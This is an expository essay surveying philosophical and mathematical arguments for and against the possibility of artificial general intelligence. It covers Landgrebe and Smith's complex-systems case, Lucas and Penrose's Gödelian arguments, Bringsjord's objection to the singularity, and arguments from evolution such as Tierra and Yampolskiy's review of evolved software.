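Deutsch proposed the principle in 1985. He showed that an ordinary Turing machine could not satisfy it for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. In quantum mechanics, applying the operator U(t) = e<sup>−iHt/ħ</sup> to an isolated system's starting state gives its state at time t. H, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's total energy, and ħ is a constant of nature. A computer given H and the starting state could calculate the state at any later time to any desired accuracy.

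Landgrebe and Smith reply that modern physics does not support the principle. In a chapter on the status of physics in their second edition, they maintain that physical theory supplies only incomplete models of nature, which work mainly in artificial or idealised settings. Their stronger answer is that nobody can measure everything needed to use the equation for a brain. Someone would have to specify H and the starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

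This answer refutes the claim that the principle shows how to build an AGI, but it is a much weaker argument for impossibility. Most engineers would never try to copy a brain particle by particle, and a simpler description might preserve everything that matters for thinking.

They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. That is the wrong standard, because a living person is also only one of many possible histories and cannot predict her environment either. In 2024 they said that no machine could mind young children in a playground or answer a heckler with a witty reply. A simulated person who did these things and everything else as well as a real person would be an AGI, even if she could not predict her environment.

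### Networks that can approximate any continuous function

Defenders of neural networks can cite a theorem too, the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved a version of it in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, working separately. The theorem concerns networks with one layer of units between input and output. Each unit multiplies the inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the total. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' results.

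If the fixed curve is not a polynomial, then for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any tolerance ε > 0, some network of this kind has an output g(x) that differs from f(x) by less than ε everywhere on that range. For example, f could be the temperature in a garden from one midnight to the next, and ε a tenth of a degree. Each unit can contribute a smooth step up or down, and with enough steps the network matches the temperature to within ε for the whole day.

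If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what she does, a large enough network might therefore reproduce it. Landgrebe and Smith make three objections:

- The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, and leaves open whether training on a limited amount of data would ever find them.
- It covers a fixed function on a bounded range, while natural systems have open and shifting ranges.
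- It presupposes a stable relation between input and output, and they doubt that complex systems have one.

Simon thinks they undervalue the result. They treat it as a limitation because it describes networks as fitting curves, but he considers a method that can fit any continuous function remarkably general.

The objection about training is correct, so only experience with actual networks can show how much they learn. The objection about stability is weaker. A person may answer the same question differently on Monday and on Friday, but a fixed function could still describe her behaviour if its input included what happened to her in between. The same total input may then lead to the same behaviour, or at least to the same probabilities of behaviour. The theorem covers only inputs of limited size, so it doesn't extend to a history that grows for ever, but human lives and memories are also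 limited.

Landgrebe and Smith reasonably conclude that the capacity of networks to represent functions "is not the bottleneck". This rules out one possible proof of impossibility, but it does not guarantee that anyone will succeed.

### No known model and no possible model

Neither reply shows that people can model a brain. But Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion requires the much stronger claim that people never will, and they offer one short proof of it. Every program breaks down into elementary operations, which the computer's circuits carry out. The computer is a logic system, so they infer that any model running on it is a model of a logic system.

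Simon objects that this confuses what a model consists of with what it represents. An equation can describe a planet's orbit without orbiting anything itself. He also mentions the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. Often the only way to find out what it will do is to run it. Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2024 that such systems mimic some aspects of a complex system's output but do not model it. They compared these systems to Penrose tilings, which never repeat although simple rules generate them. They assume that reproducing part of a system's behaviour cannot amount to modelling it, which is the point in dispute.

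Landgrebe and Smith's case for B2 is mostly a long survey of the kinds of model scientists use, with reasons why each falls short. Simon finds it persuasive enough to grant B2 for the sake of argument, and the state of neuroscience gives B2 some support. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Researchers have mapped every connection between them, but as of 2023 they still could not model the worm's behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith also note that the standard textbook of neuroscience summarises about a century of research in 1,696 pages with almost no mathematics.

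Rapaport complains that the book contains no proof like the one for the halting problem, mainly because such a survey covers only the methods that people know. He notes that the book repeatedly says no "existing" or "known" mathematics will do. At one point it even predicts that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but then adds that leading figures have ruled out the revolution required. It cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, and says that the discovery would have to be more far-reaching than the differential calculus. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined the calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

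In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith answered that the obstacle is permanent because mathematics describes only regularities. They attributed this limit to the "almost certainly biological" foundations of human mathematical skill. This differs from their 2022 book, where they said that a solution was impossible for "a priori reasons of mathematics" and expressly not because of any shortcoming in human brains. By 2026 they were writing that they did not think the human mind could create the necessary mathematics, even with the help of learning algorithms. Such a limit would at most make AGI impossible in practice. The evidence for it is that able people have tried and failed, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone will succeed but does not show that no one ever will.

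Mathematics can also describe some irregular behaviour. Nobody can predict the next toss in the gamble, but a short program can generate runs of wins and losses that no test would distinguish from real ones. Landgrebe and Smith disagree most sharply with their critics about whether an AGI requires prediction or only needs to produce the right kind of behaviour.

### How much of the brain a machine would have to copy

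Rapaport argues that simulation may be enough, because every model leaves things out and people also act on partial models of the world. A driver, for example, has no mathematical proof that she will arrive safely. A self-driving car would improve on her if it had fewer serious accidents, even if some were of a new kind. He compares the book's argument to saying that a ladder is the only way to reach the moon and no ladder is long enough, which leaves out rockets.

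Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2024 that he had misread them, because their argument does not require perfect emulation. They wrote that people don't understand how even a parrot deals with a new situation, and so have no idea how to emulate it "at any level of exactness". But some passages in their book set a very high standard. Rapaport quotes them as saying that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI that takes over complex human tasks, and that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides. If approximate success is enough, they have to show that partial models will always fall short of the human level, and the difficulty of building a complete model does not show that.

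He also asked what turbulence, one of their main examples of a process that mathematics can't model, has to do with thinking. They answered that blood flows turbulently through the brain's vessels, and that the spread of electric currents in the brain has features of turbulence. In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith similarly argued that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system, since drugs or disease that disturb part of the brain can impair it. These facts show that a brain depends on its parts, but not that every intelligent system needs the same parts. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly even though they still don't understand feathers.

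Simon attributes roughly this argument to Landgrebe and Smith. People cope with complex systems such as the weather, markets and one another. A computer could cope only by modelling those systems adequately, which is impossible, so the brain is not a computer. Simon replies that people don't cope in the sense of mastering complex systems, since they can't tell whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now and few investors beat the market. They cope in the sense of getting by, using rules of thumb such as packing both suntan lotion and an umbrella. A computer can follow rules of thumb without a complete model of the weather.

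In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith denied that their book contains this argument. They agreed that the argument has a flaw, and advised Simon to repair it by giving up the idea that the brain is a kind of computer. They added that human intelligence can apply itself to any subject, place or time, and that this universality belongs to a complex system and not to a computer. In disowning the argument, they did not answer Simon's point that incomplete models might be enough for a machine, as they are for people, and their claim about universality repeats the conclusion they set out to prove.

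Simon also distinguishes copying a particular system from producing another of the same kind, which bears on B1, the premise that emulation requires prediction. Meteorologists cannot say far in advance which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes do. Similarly, Simon grants that nobody may ever build a copy of a given person that makes every choice she would make. An artificial mind would only have to belong to the broad class of systems with human-level intelligence. He compares it with the drum machines of the 1980s, which could not reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer but still made music. Landgrebe and Smith do not address this distinction in their reply. They respond instead to his remark that some computational intelligence might outperform people at gaining power, saying that computers can never have a will. That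 claim concerns motives and sets no limit on how well a machine might solve problems.

The argument therefore depends most on A2, the premise that emulating the human system is the only way to AGI. Someone can accept that the brain is a complex system and that nobody will ever predict such a system in detail, and still expect AGI by a route that doesn't require such a prediction. To defend A2, Landgrebe and Smith reject the alternatives, including machines that evolve. They also rely on a general claim about engineering, stated in 2024, that people can build a device to meet given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts the device's behaviour.

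Even if that claim is true, it requires a model of the device, and a device that performs as well as a brain may be far easier to model than a brain. The claim also has exceptions, one of which Landgrebe and Smith gave in the same reply. They wrote that testing a machine need not involve mathematics, and that no mathematical model exists for how friction slows car or aircraft tyres. Manufacturers still build tyres, and they test their grip by driving on them.

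## Do Gödel's theorem and the limits of computation put people beyond machines?

Rapaport complained that Landgrebe and Smith offer no mathematical proof of impossibility. Lucas and Penrose claim to have one. Both start from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 and argue that people can establish truths that no computer can.

### A true sentence that arithmetic cannot prove

A formal system is a list of axioms, or starting assumptions, together with rules for deriving further statements, all precise enough that a computer could check any proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, has axioms such as x + 0 = x. It also has a principle of induction, which is that if something is true of 0, and is true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, then it is true of every whole number. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's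 first incompleteness theorem is that for any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic, there is a true statement about whole numbers that the system cannot prove.

Gödel began by giving every formula and proof a number. In a simplified version of his code, where 0 is coded as 1 and the equals sign as 2, the formula 0 = 0 becomes 121. Whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another is then a question of arithmetic, much like whether one number divides another. Peano arithmetic can therefore express statements about its own proofs.

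He then constructed a sentence about itself. He started with the formula "putting x into the blank of formula number x gives a sentence that has no proof", where x marks the blank. This formula also has a number, n. Putting n into its blank gives a sentence, G, which states that putting n into the blank of formula number n gives a sentence that has no proof. That sentence is G itself, so G in effect states "G has no proof in Peano arithmetic".

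Suppose Peano arithmetic proved G. Some number would code the proof, and the system could confirm this by calculation. It would then also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is true because it states exactly that.

This reasoning can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then G". If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

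### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from the first theorem that minds are not machines:

1. A machine works by a finite set of rules, so whatever it can prove about numbers corresponds to the theorems of some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, G(S), that the machine cannot prove.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(S) is true.
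4. So the person can do something that this machine cannot.
5. The same holds for any machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

For example, a machine that prints the theorems of Peano arithmetic will never print G, but a student who has read the proof accepts G. An engineer can build a second machine with G as an extra axiom, but that machine will have its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine that adds Gödel sentences endlessly must follow some finite rule, so it too will have a Gödel sentence.

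Turing had objected in 1950 that a person could outdo only one machine at a time in this way. Lucas replied that one is enough, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine has to say which machine it is, and Lucas will then find that machine's Gödel sentence.

### Knowing that a system is consistent

Most critics reject step 3. The student learns from Gödel's proof only that G is true if Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Peano arithmetic can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, she must also know that Peano arithmetic is consistent. She has good grounds for believing this, since nearly all mathematicians trust Peano arithmetic. It is much less clear that she has good grounds for believing that a system describing all her own reasoning is consistent.

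Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considers what would follow if a sound system F, one that proves only truths, captured human reasoning. F could prove "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true", but it could prove neither G(F) nor its own consistency. People would likewise be unable to tell that F was consistent. Chalmers finds this unsurprising, because F might be as complicated as the brain.

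The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the same point in *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose* (1995), a review of Penrose's second book on the subject. Putnam imagines a program that matches an ideal mathematician and fills a volume the size of the New York telephone book. Someone could work out the program's Gödel sentence by a routine procedure and still have no idea whether the sentence was true. Putnam accuses Lucas of confusing two statements, the everyday claim that mathematicians' methods are consistent and the enormously complex statement that Gödel's procedure would produce from a full description of those methods.

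Lucas had considered the problem of consistency in 1961. One can derive anything from a contradiction, including 1 = 2, but people don't assert just anything, and they withdraw one side of a contradiction when they notice it. He therefore called human inconsistencies "mistakes rather than set policies". But people can be determined to remove contradictions without knowing that none remain, and Lucas himself admitted that early set theory, which had seemed to be common sense, turned out to be inconsistent.

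A program can have the same policy. Putnam observes that some programs withdraw statements they had counted as proved, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to them. Lucas maintained that a self-correcting machine still follows definite rules, and that Gödel's method can be applied to those rules. But the rules determine only what the program prints and withdraws. They need not provide a mechanical way to list the statements it will never withdraw, and without such a list Lucas has no formal system to which he can apply Gödel's method.

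People also cannot consistently assert certain true sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes C. H. Whiteley's 1962 reply, which uses the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting this sentence, but anyone else can assert it consistently. This does not show that other people have a mental ability that Lucas lacks.

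### Penrose's version

Penrose defended the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He first concluded that mathematicians do not rely on any algorithm they can know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this, but he and Putnam point out that mathematicians might still be running an algorithm whose soundness they cannot establish.

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, which most reviewers missed. Penrose (1996) restated it in a reply to his critics:

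1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of proof open to people. For short, "I am F".
2. Those methods are sound, so F is sound. F′, which is F with the added assumption "I am F", is sound too.
3. So G(F′), the Gödel sentence of F′, is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But I have just derived G(F′) from the assumption that I am F, which is exactly the kind of reasoning F′ contains.
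6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whatever system F may be.

If F is Peano arithmetic, the conclusion is true and unremarkable. Mathematicians know methods that go beyond Peano arithmetic, such as the one Gerhard Gentzen used in 1936 to prove it consistent. Penrose claims that the same reasoning works for every F, including one that nobody can understand.

Chalmers thinks the mistake is in step 2, where the reasoner claims to know beyond doubt that her own methods are sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, another of the reviewers, he showed that this claim leads to a contradiction without any mention of F. Write B(X) for "I believe X". Gödel's method yields a sentence H that is equivalent to not-B(H), or "I do not believe H". The reasoner then argues:

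- If I believed H, I would believe that I believe it, and also that I do not. So B(H) implies B(contradiction).
- I know that I am consistent, so not-B(contradiction).
- Therefore I do not believe H. That is what H states, so H is true.
- Having concluded that H is true, I believe it, and so I believe a contradiction.

Chalmers concludes that Penrose rejected the wrong premise, since nothing here assumes that the reasoner is a computer. People's reasoning may be sound, but they cannot know that with complete certainty.

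Penrose replied that the problem disappears if reasoners claim to be infallible only about what he calls P-sentences, which state that a particular computation never stops. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example because it is equivalent to saying that a search for an exception would never end. Gödel sentences are also P-sentences, but "I do not believe H" generally is not, so a being that announced only correct verdicts on P-sentences could believe without contradiction that all its verdicts were correct.

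This reply shows that self-trust need not be contradictory. If the reasoner is a computer, however, "I will never assert H" states that a certain computation never reaches a certain result, so it is a P-sentence after all. A computer that knew its own program and certified its own soundness would still contradict itself. Penrose infers that people are not computers, because they rightly trust their methods of proof. But a computer with the same confidence could go through his six steps and falsely conclude that it was not a computer. Going through the steps is therefore no evidence of whether a reasoner is a computer. To reach Penrose's conclusion, people would need independent assurance that their trust in themselves is infallible.

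Penrose bases that assurance on an ideal of mathematical proof. Individual mathematicians make mistakes, but they can correct them, and he says all of science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a flawed proof of the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any map), which Alfred Kempe published in 1879 and nobody refuted until 1890. Science did not collapse in those eleven years, so it seems to need only reliable mathematics, which is much less than Penrose requires. Putnam adds that finding the program an actual mathematician's brain runs is a different task from finding one that an ideal mathematician would run. Building a machine as good as people requires only the first.

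Penrose also doubts that an unfathomable algorithm for mathematics could ever have arisen. He thinks natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, since it could hardly have equipped people's ancestors for problems beyond modern set theory. That is plausible, but it gives no reason to think the capacity is non-computable. He also argues that engineers who trained a robot mathematician would know the training procedure and could derive from it the formal system that the robot embodied. They might well be able to write that system down, but, as with Putnam's telephone book, they would have no way of knowing that it was sound.

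McCullough, whom *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (Sarma, 2006) quotes at length, drew a more modest conclusion. He agreed that people cannot formalise their own reasoning and be certain that the result is sound, but he took this as a limit on how well any reasoner can examine itself, not as a way in which computers fall short of people.

### What Gödel concluded

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or some Diophantine problems are absolutely unsolvable. Diophantine problems concern whole-number solutions to equations such as x² + y² = z². If one were absolutely unsolvable, people could never find a method of proof that settled it.

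If a sound machine could prove everything that people can, its Gödel sentence would be true, but neither the machine nor any person could prove it. That sentence can be rewritten as a statement that a certain equation has no solution. To rule out the machine, someone would have to show that people can in principle solve every such problem, and nobody has. Lucas believes that Gödel privately rejected the second possibility, but Gödel did not claim that his theorem excluded it. Penrose reports that Gödel could not rule out a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical insight. People might even discover such a machine by experiment, though they could never see that it was sound.

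The logician Solomon Feferman reviewed *Shadows of the Mind* and corrected several of Penrose's statements about the logic. His criticism carries weight because he, too, did not think the mind was a computer. According to Penrose, Feferman judged the long effort to prove this point from Gödel's theorem "largely wasted". Penrose accepted the corrections and said that they left his main arguments intact.

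### Physics that no computer could follow

Lucas took his argument to show that the mind is not a machine. Penrose holds that the brain produces the mind by physical processes, so he concludes that if people can do something non-computable, some physical process must be non-computable too. His position is therefore compatible with materialism but not with the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle.

Penrose looks for the missing process in quantum mechanics. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of alternative states, such as two positions of one particle. A measurement finds only one of them, and physicists disagree about why. Penrose proposes that a superposition becomes unstable when its alternatives involve different arrangements of mass, and that it collapses by itself after roughly ħ/E, where E is a measure of the gravitational difference between the alternatives. With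 the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he suggested that such collapses occur in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells, and alter the strength of connections across the brain. The non-computable part would be how one alternative is selected over the others.

Penrose has reasons from physics for expecting a new theory of collapse, but very little evidence that the theory would be non-computable. In 1996 he called his reasons "far from conclusive" and said the theory had yet to be discovered. Other physicists had proposed a very similar mechanism in which the outcome is random. He also conceded that no experiment could show directly that nature is non-computable. Physicists would have to test a theory in other ways and then prove mathematically that it was non-computable.

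The biology is also uncertain. The physicist Stanley Klein objected that the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy for delicate quantum states, and Penrose agreed that explaining how such states could last in microtubules or spread between nerve cells was a fundamental problem. The case for non-computable physics in the brain therefore rests mainly on the argument from Gödel's theorem.

That argument also requires a very strange physics. A Turing machine with an "oracle" that supplies correct answers to the halting problem can do things that no computer can, but Gödel's reasoning still applies to it. The reasoning also applies to a machine with a stronger oracle that settles the halting problem for the first machine. Penrose accepts that the physics of understanding would have to surpass a whole hierarchy of such machines. One could equally conclude that the argument proves too much,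 since it would count against almost any exact description of how people reason.

### Machines that build machines

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, uses the claim that minds surpass computers against the singularity, the runaway growth in machine intelligence that Good's argument predicts. In outline:

1. Human minds have powers that no Turing machine has.
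2. The first artificial intelligence that people build will be equivalent to a Turing machine.
3. Any machine that a Turing machine designs and builds will be equivalent to a Turing machine.
4. So every machine in the chain will be equivalent to a Turing machine, however long the chain.
5. So no machine in the chain will equal the human mind, let alone surpass it.

The chain is like a sum of even numbers, which never comes to an odd number however many of them one adds.

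Without the first premise, the argument does not put people beyond machines, because if human reasoning is computable, the same theoretical limits apply to both. Two machines with the same theoretical limits can also differ hugely in ability, as a champion chess program and a beginner's program do when they run on the same computer. Whether a program can write a better one, and whether algorithmic information theory limits the improvement, are separate questions.

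Bringsjord supported the premise informally in a 2022 podcast interview for Mind Matters, saying that most of what people admire in human intelligence, including creativity, is not fully achieved by any known algorithm. That is far from proof that no such algorithm exists. Rapaport's *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft for a debate book with Bringsjord, argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could establish that some part of cognition is non-computable, and that no such proof is as generally accepted as the halting theorem.

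*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) makes a different objection, that believers in the singularity rely on faith because they have neither rational argument nor observation on their side. Even if that was fair in 2011, a poorly supported prediction can still come true.

The third premise is also open to question if the first is true. If engineers could build devices that use the same non-computable physics as the brain, as Chalmers suggested, a computer could run the factory that made them. Lucas allowed for something like this. He wrote that if a very complicated system of valves and relays ever answered its own Gödel question correctly, its builders would have created a mind, and the system would no longer count as a machine in his sense.

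### If the argument were sound

Even if Lucas were right, his conclusion would be narrow. He said machines might outdo people in nearly all respects, and he called the question they cannot answer "rather niggling, even trivial". A system that greatly outperformed people in medicine, engineering, law and nearly all of mathematics would still count as a superintelligence, even if it could never prove one particular sentence about its own program.

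People also show no general ability to solve uncomputable problems. Someone who could decide every P-sentence could settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. The halting theorem rules out a single program that gives the right answer in all of infinitely many cases. But for any finite list of yes-or-no questions, some program prints all the right answers, even if it just reads them from a stored table. The philosopher Tim Maudlin used this fact against Penrose, since everything a person ever says or writes is finite.

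Penrose answered that a table for every possible conversation would be too large to build, and that whoever filled it in would first have to know the answers. Maudlin's point still means that no theorem about computability prevents a machine from outperforming every person on every problem that people actually solve. Penrose expects that a computer without understanding would eventually reveal that it lacks understanding if questioned closely enough. That prediction does not follow from Gödel's theorem, and people can now check it against machines' recent achievements in mathematics.

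## Can machine design reproduce what evolution did?

On the usual scientific view nobody designed the human brain, and one of the two routes to AI that Chalmers describes starts from that fact. In premises, the argument is:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did so, people will be able to produce AI within centuries.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI.

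Premise 2 depends on a comparison between natural selection and engineering. Natural selection has no foresight. Organisms vary, and the traits of those that leave more offspring spread. Engineers can plan, reuse a good idea from one machine in another, and reject a bad design before building it. If a process with none of these advantages produced human intelligence, people who have them should be able to build a machine with the same level of intelligence, and much faster.

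Landgrebe and Smith take their definition of intelligence from the philosopher Max Scheler. By this definition, an organism behaves intelligently when it deals appropriately with a new situation, suddenly and without trial and error. Evolution works only by trial and error, so by their own definition an unintelligent process produced intelligence.

Chalmers lists several ways to resist the argument. A critic could hold that evolution needed help from a superintelligence or from some non-mechanical process, as an advocate of intelligent design might. Others could say that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for people ever to duplicate. Materialists can also make these last two objections. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, have to attack premise 2.

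The argument is also meant to show that AI could surpass human intelligence, because people who had evolved a human-level AI could improve the evolutionary procedure or run it for longer.

### Rerunning, borrowing and designing

People could reproduce what evolution did in three different ways. One is to rerun evolution, either with creatures and their surroundings or with a simulation detailed enough to stand in for them.

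Another approach is to borrow only evolution's method, by running an evolutionary algorithm. Suppose an engineer wants to design an antenna. Her program generates a hundred randomly bent wires and scores each one by calculating how well it would pick up a signal. It keeps the ten best, makes slightly altered copies of them, scores those, and repeats the cycle thousands of times. The engineer has to write the rule that assigns the scores, which is called the fitness function.

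People could also reach the same result by design, using any method that works. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that something heavier than air could fly long before people managed it. The builders of the first aircraft used a fixed wing and an engine, which no bird has, instead of rerunning the evolution of birds or breeding better gliders from random ones.

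Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out two separate arguments from evolution. The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on computers becoming fast enough to match the relevant part of natural selection. The argument from problem difficulty is that evolution's success in producing intelligence suggests the problem is not extremely hard, so engineers will solve it somehow.

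They point out a weakness in the argument from problem difficulty. The history of life does not show that engineers can solve whatever blind selection can solve, so the argument needs a separate reason to think they can. Someone confident enough in engineers to expect them to solve even problems that defeat blind selection would not need the history of life at all.

Moravec's comparison is also limited, because a critic can reply that birds were evidence only that feathered animals can fly, and that brains are likewise evidence only that living tissue can think. To show that this is more than a possibility, the critic has to name something that living things have and machines must lack.

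### Machines with a fixed phase space

Landgrebe and Smith say that machines lack the ability to evolve. An evolving system's phase space, or set of possible states, keeps changing as new kinds of parts and behaviour appear. They define a machine as a logic system that people plan and create to produce an intended behaviour, and say that engineers always design machines using a model with a constant phase space.

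A pendulum has a constant phase space. Each of its states is a combination of an angle and a speed, and this remains true however long it swings. A population of fish is different, because some of its descendants may have lungs and legs. A list of every possible state of gills and fins would not include those.

Schulz and Hastings, in *What is a machine?*, agree with Landgrebe and Smith that nobody could engineer a whole emulation of the brain, but reply that engineers could build something that then evolves. They imagine an ancient civilisation of inorganic beings who mastered organic chemistry and made simple bacteria that copied themselves. In this scenario, some of the bacteria reached the Earth frozen in drifting matter, and people are their descendants.

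They think this story is highly improbable but could have happened. They define an evolutionary machine as the offspring of a line of machines that replicated, mutated and survived in some environment. By that definition, the people in the story are intelligent machines. If nothing rules the story out, it is possible for intelligence to descend from an artefact.

They also mention that some engineers who study self-replicating machines for use in space already treat evolution among the copies as a danger to prevent. They add that in an experiment called DishBrain, researchers used artificial feedback to get about 800,000 human nerve cells in a dish to play the computer game Pong, which makes the distinction between building a thing and growing it less clear.

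Landgrebe and Smith answered in 2024 that a machine always remains a machine. They said it cannot have evolutionary properties because its makers used a model with a constant phase space, and that the same would be true of any device not yet invented. They described the thought experiments as close to science fiction.

This answer assumes that a thing can never do more than its makers' model covers. The makers of the bacteria in the story would have needed a model of how a cell copies itself, but not of the fish and people that came billions of years later. Landgrebe and Smith can insist that the bacteria were therefore never machines. But then their conclusion is true by definition, and it does not rule out people making an intelligent artefact and calling it something else. Schulz and Hastings similarly say that such a system would not fit Landgrebe and Smith's definition of a machine.

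Software seems to fit Landgrebe and Smith's argument better, since a computer's memory does have a fixed number of states. But a laptop with eight gigabytes of memory has 2<sup>64,000,000,000</sup> possible states, a number with about 19 billion digits, and a finite set that large leaves room for new things. Novelists still write new novels, even though the possible novels of up to a million characters in the Latin alphabet also form a finite set.

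Whether a phase space changes also depends on how one describes the system. A fish and a lizard are both arrangements of the same few kinds of particle under the same laws. Something new appears only when a biologist describes them in terms of gills and legs. Similarly, a computer described bit by bit never gains new possible states, but it can gain new kinds of program. Landgrebe and Smith describe organisms by their organs and computers by their bits, which makes the two look more different than they are.

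They could still object that an animal constantly exchanges matter and energy with an open world, while a simulated creature exists only in a computer's memory, closed off from that world. This is a good objection to some simulations, but it is weaker against a robot or a computer with sensors and a network connection.

### Uses that nobody can list in advance

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, object on similar grounds but concentrate on what things are for. They use the word "affordance" for an opportunity that the surroundings offer a creature. A branch, for example, affords a perch to a bird and firewood to a person. In outline, they argue:

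1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
2. An algorithm can handle only what someone has defined in advance.
3. So no algorithm can take advantage of new affordances, as organisms do.
4. General intelligence requires this ability, so AGI is out of reach for AI as people now pursue it, which relies on algorithms.

They add that evolution can stay open-ended, continually producing radically new things, only if the organisms in it are agents in their own right. If so, an evolutionary algorithm would eventually stop producing radically new things.

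Feathers illustrate step 1. Dinosaurs that could not fly had them, probably for warmth or display, and their descendants later used them to fly. People eventually used them for pens, pillows and arrows. Probably no one could have listed all these uses when feathers first evolved.

Step 2 is much less convincing. A program can discover a use by trying things out, without a list of uses. For example, a simulated robot that has to reach a high shelf might push various objects under it. If a suitcase is tall and strong enough, the robot will learn to stand on it, even though nobody told it that a suitcase can be a step. The new use follows from the rules for weight and height that the programmer supplied.

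Something like this happened in Tierra, a system that the ecologist Tom Ray built around 1990. Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that copied itself, placed it in a computer's memory, and introduced random errors into the copying. Some of its descendants had only 45 instructions and could no longer copy themselves. These parasites reproduced by running their neighbours' copying instructions. Ray had not put parasites into the system or listed a neighbour's code as something a program could use. *Digital Evolution*, an article about this research, quotes the physicist Christoph Adami, who called Tierra a proof that "computer programs can evolve".

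Tierra is a counterexample to the claim that no algorithm can ever produce an unlisted use, but it does not show that an algorithm can keep producing such uses indefinitely, as life has. It is also unclear whether general intelligence requires an endless supply, since each person discovers only a limited number of new uses in a lifetime.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that organisms can set their own goals, and algorithms cannot, because living cells continually manufacture their own parts. But a system does not need to choose its goals to be good at achieving them. If doctors gave a machine a list of diseases and it cured them all, it would outperform all medical researchers without having chosen any of its goals.

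Roli and colleagues also deny that the actions of AI systems come from the "historicity" of their internal organization. A commenter in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, replies that the phrase seems to be an obscure way of saying "memory". Language models have memory in the billions of numbers set during their training. This is a fair answer about history, but it doesn't address Jaeger's point about self-manufacture, because a language model does not build or repair the chips it runs on.

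### Why programmers do not evolve software

On 1 April 2016 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy joked on social media that Google was laying off programmers because it would evolve its software from then on. Several journalists asked him for interviews. He then looked for an explanation of why nobody actually does this, but found none.

In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) reviewed the results of evolutionary computing and found no case in which anyone had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. Mind Matters' *Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers?* quotes his verdict that the results people had called competitive with human work were "just optimizations". Optimization in this sense includes finding the best shape for an antenna but not writing a word processor. He added that most of the progress came from using more computing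 power to search more possibilities, which would also have improved a random search.

Yampolskiy considered several explanations. He doubted that so many programmers were incompetent or had misunderstood Darwin. He thought badly chosen fitness functions and the halting problem could not be the whole answer either, because human programmers face the same difficulties and still write software. He also considered that the theory of evolution might be wrong or incomplete, but called this an extraordinary claim that one could accept only after discarding all the others. Mind Matters, which belongs to the pro-intelligent-design Discovery Institute, gives this last explanation more weight and ends by asking whether Darwin's theory is the final account.

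Yampolskiy himself blamed the size of the search. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* concludes that the space of working programs is "very large and discrete", and that the usual evolutionary methods fail where fitness does not change smoothly. Bending an antenna by one more degree makes its signal slightly stronger or weaker, so a search can follow the improvement. But deleting one bracket from a payroll program stops it running, and the resulting score of zero provides no information about which change to try next.

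His survey is good evidence that this method had not produced complex software by 2018, but it provides little evidence about other methods. He concluded only that the search requires too much computation to succeed "as currently attempted". He is also an unlikely ally for the sceptics, since he has warned for years that people may be unable to control a superintelligence.

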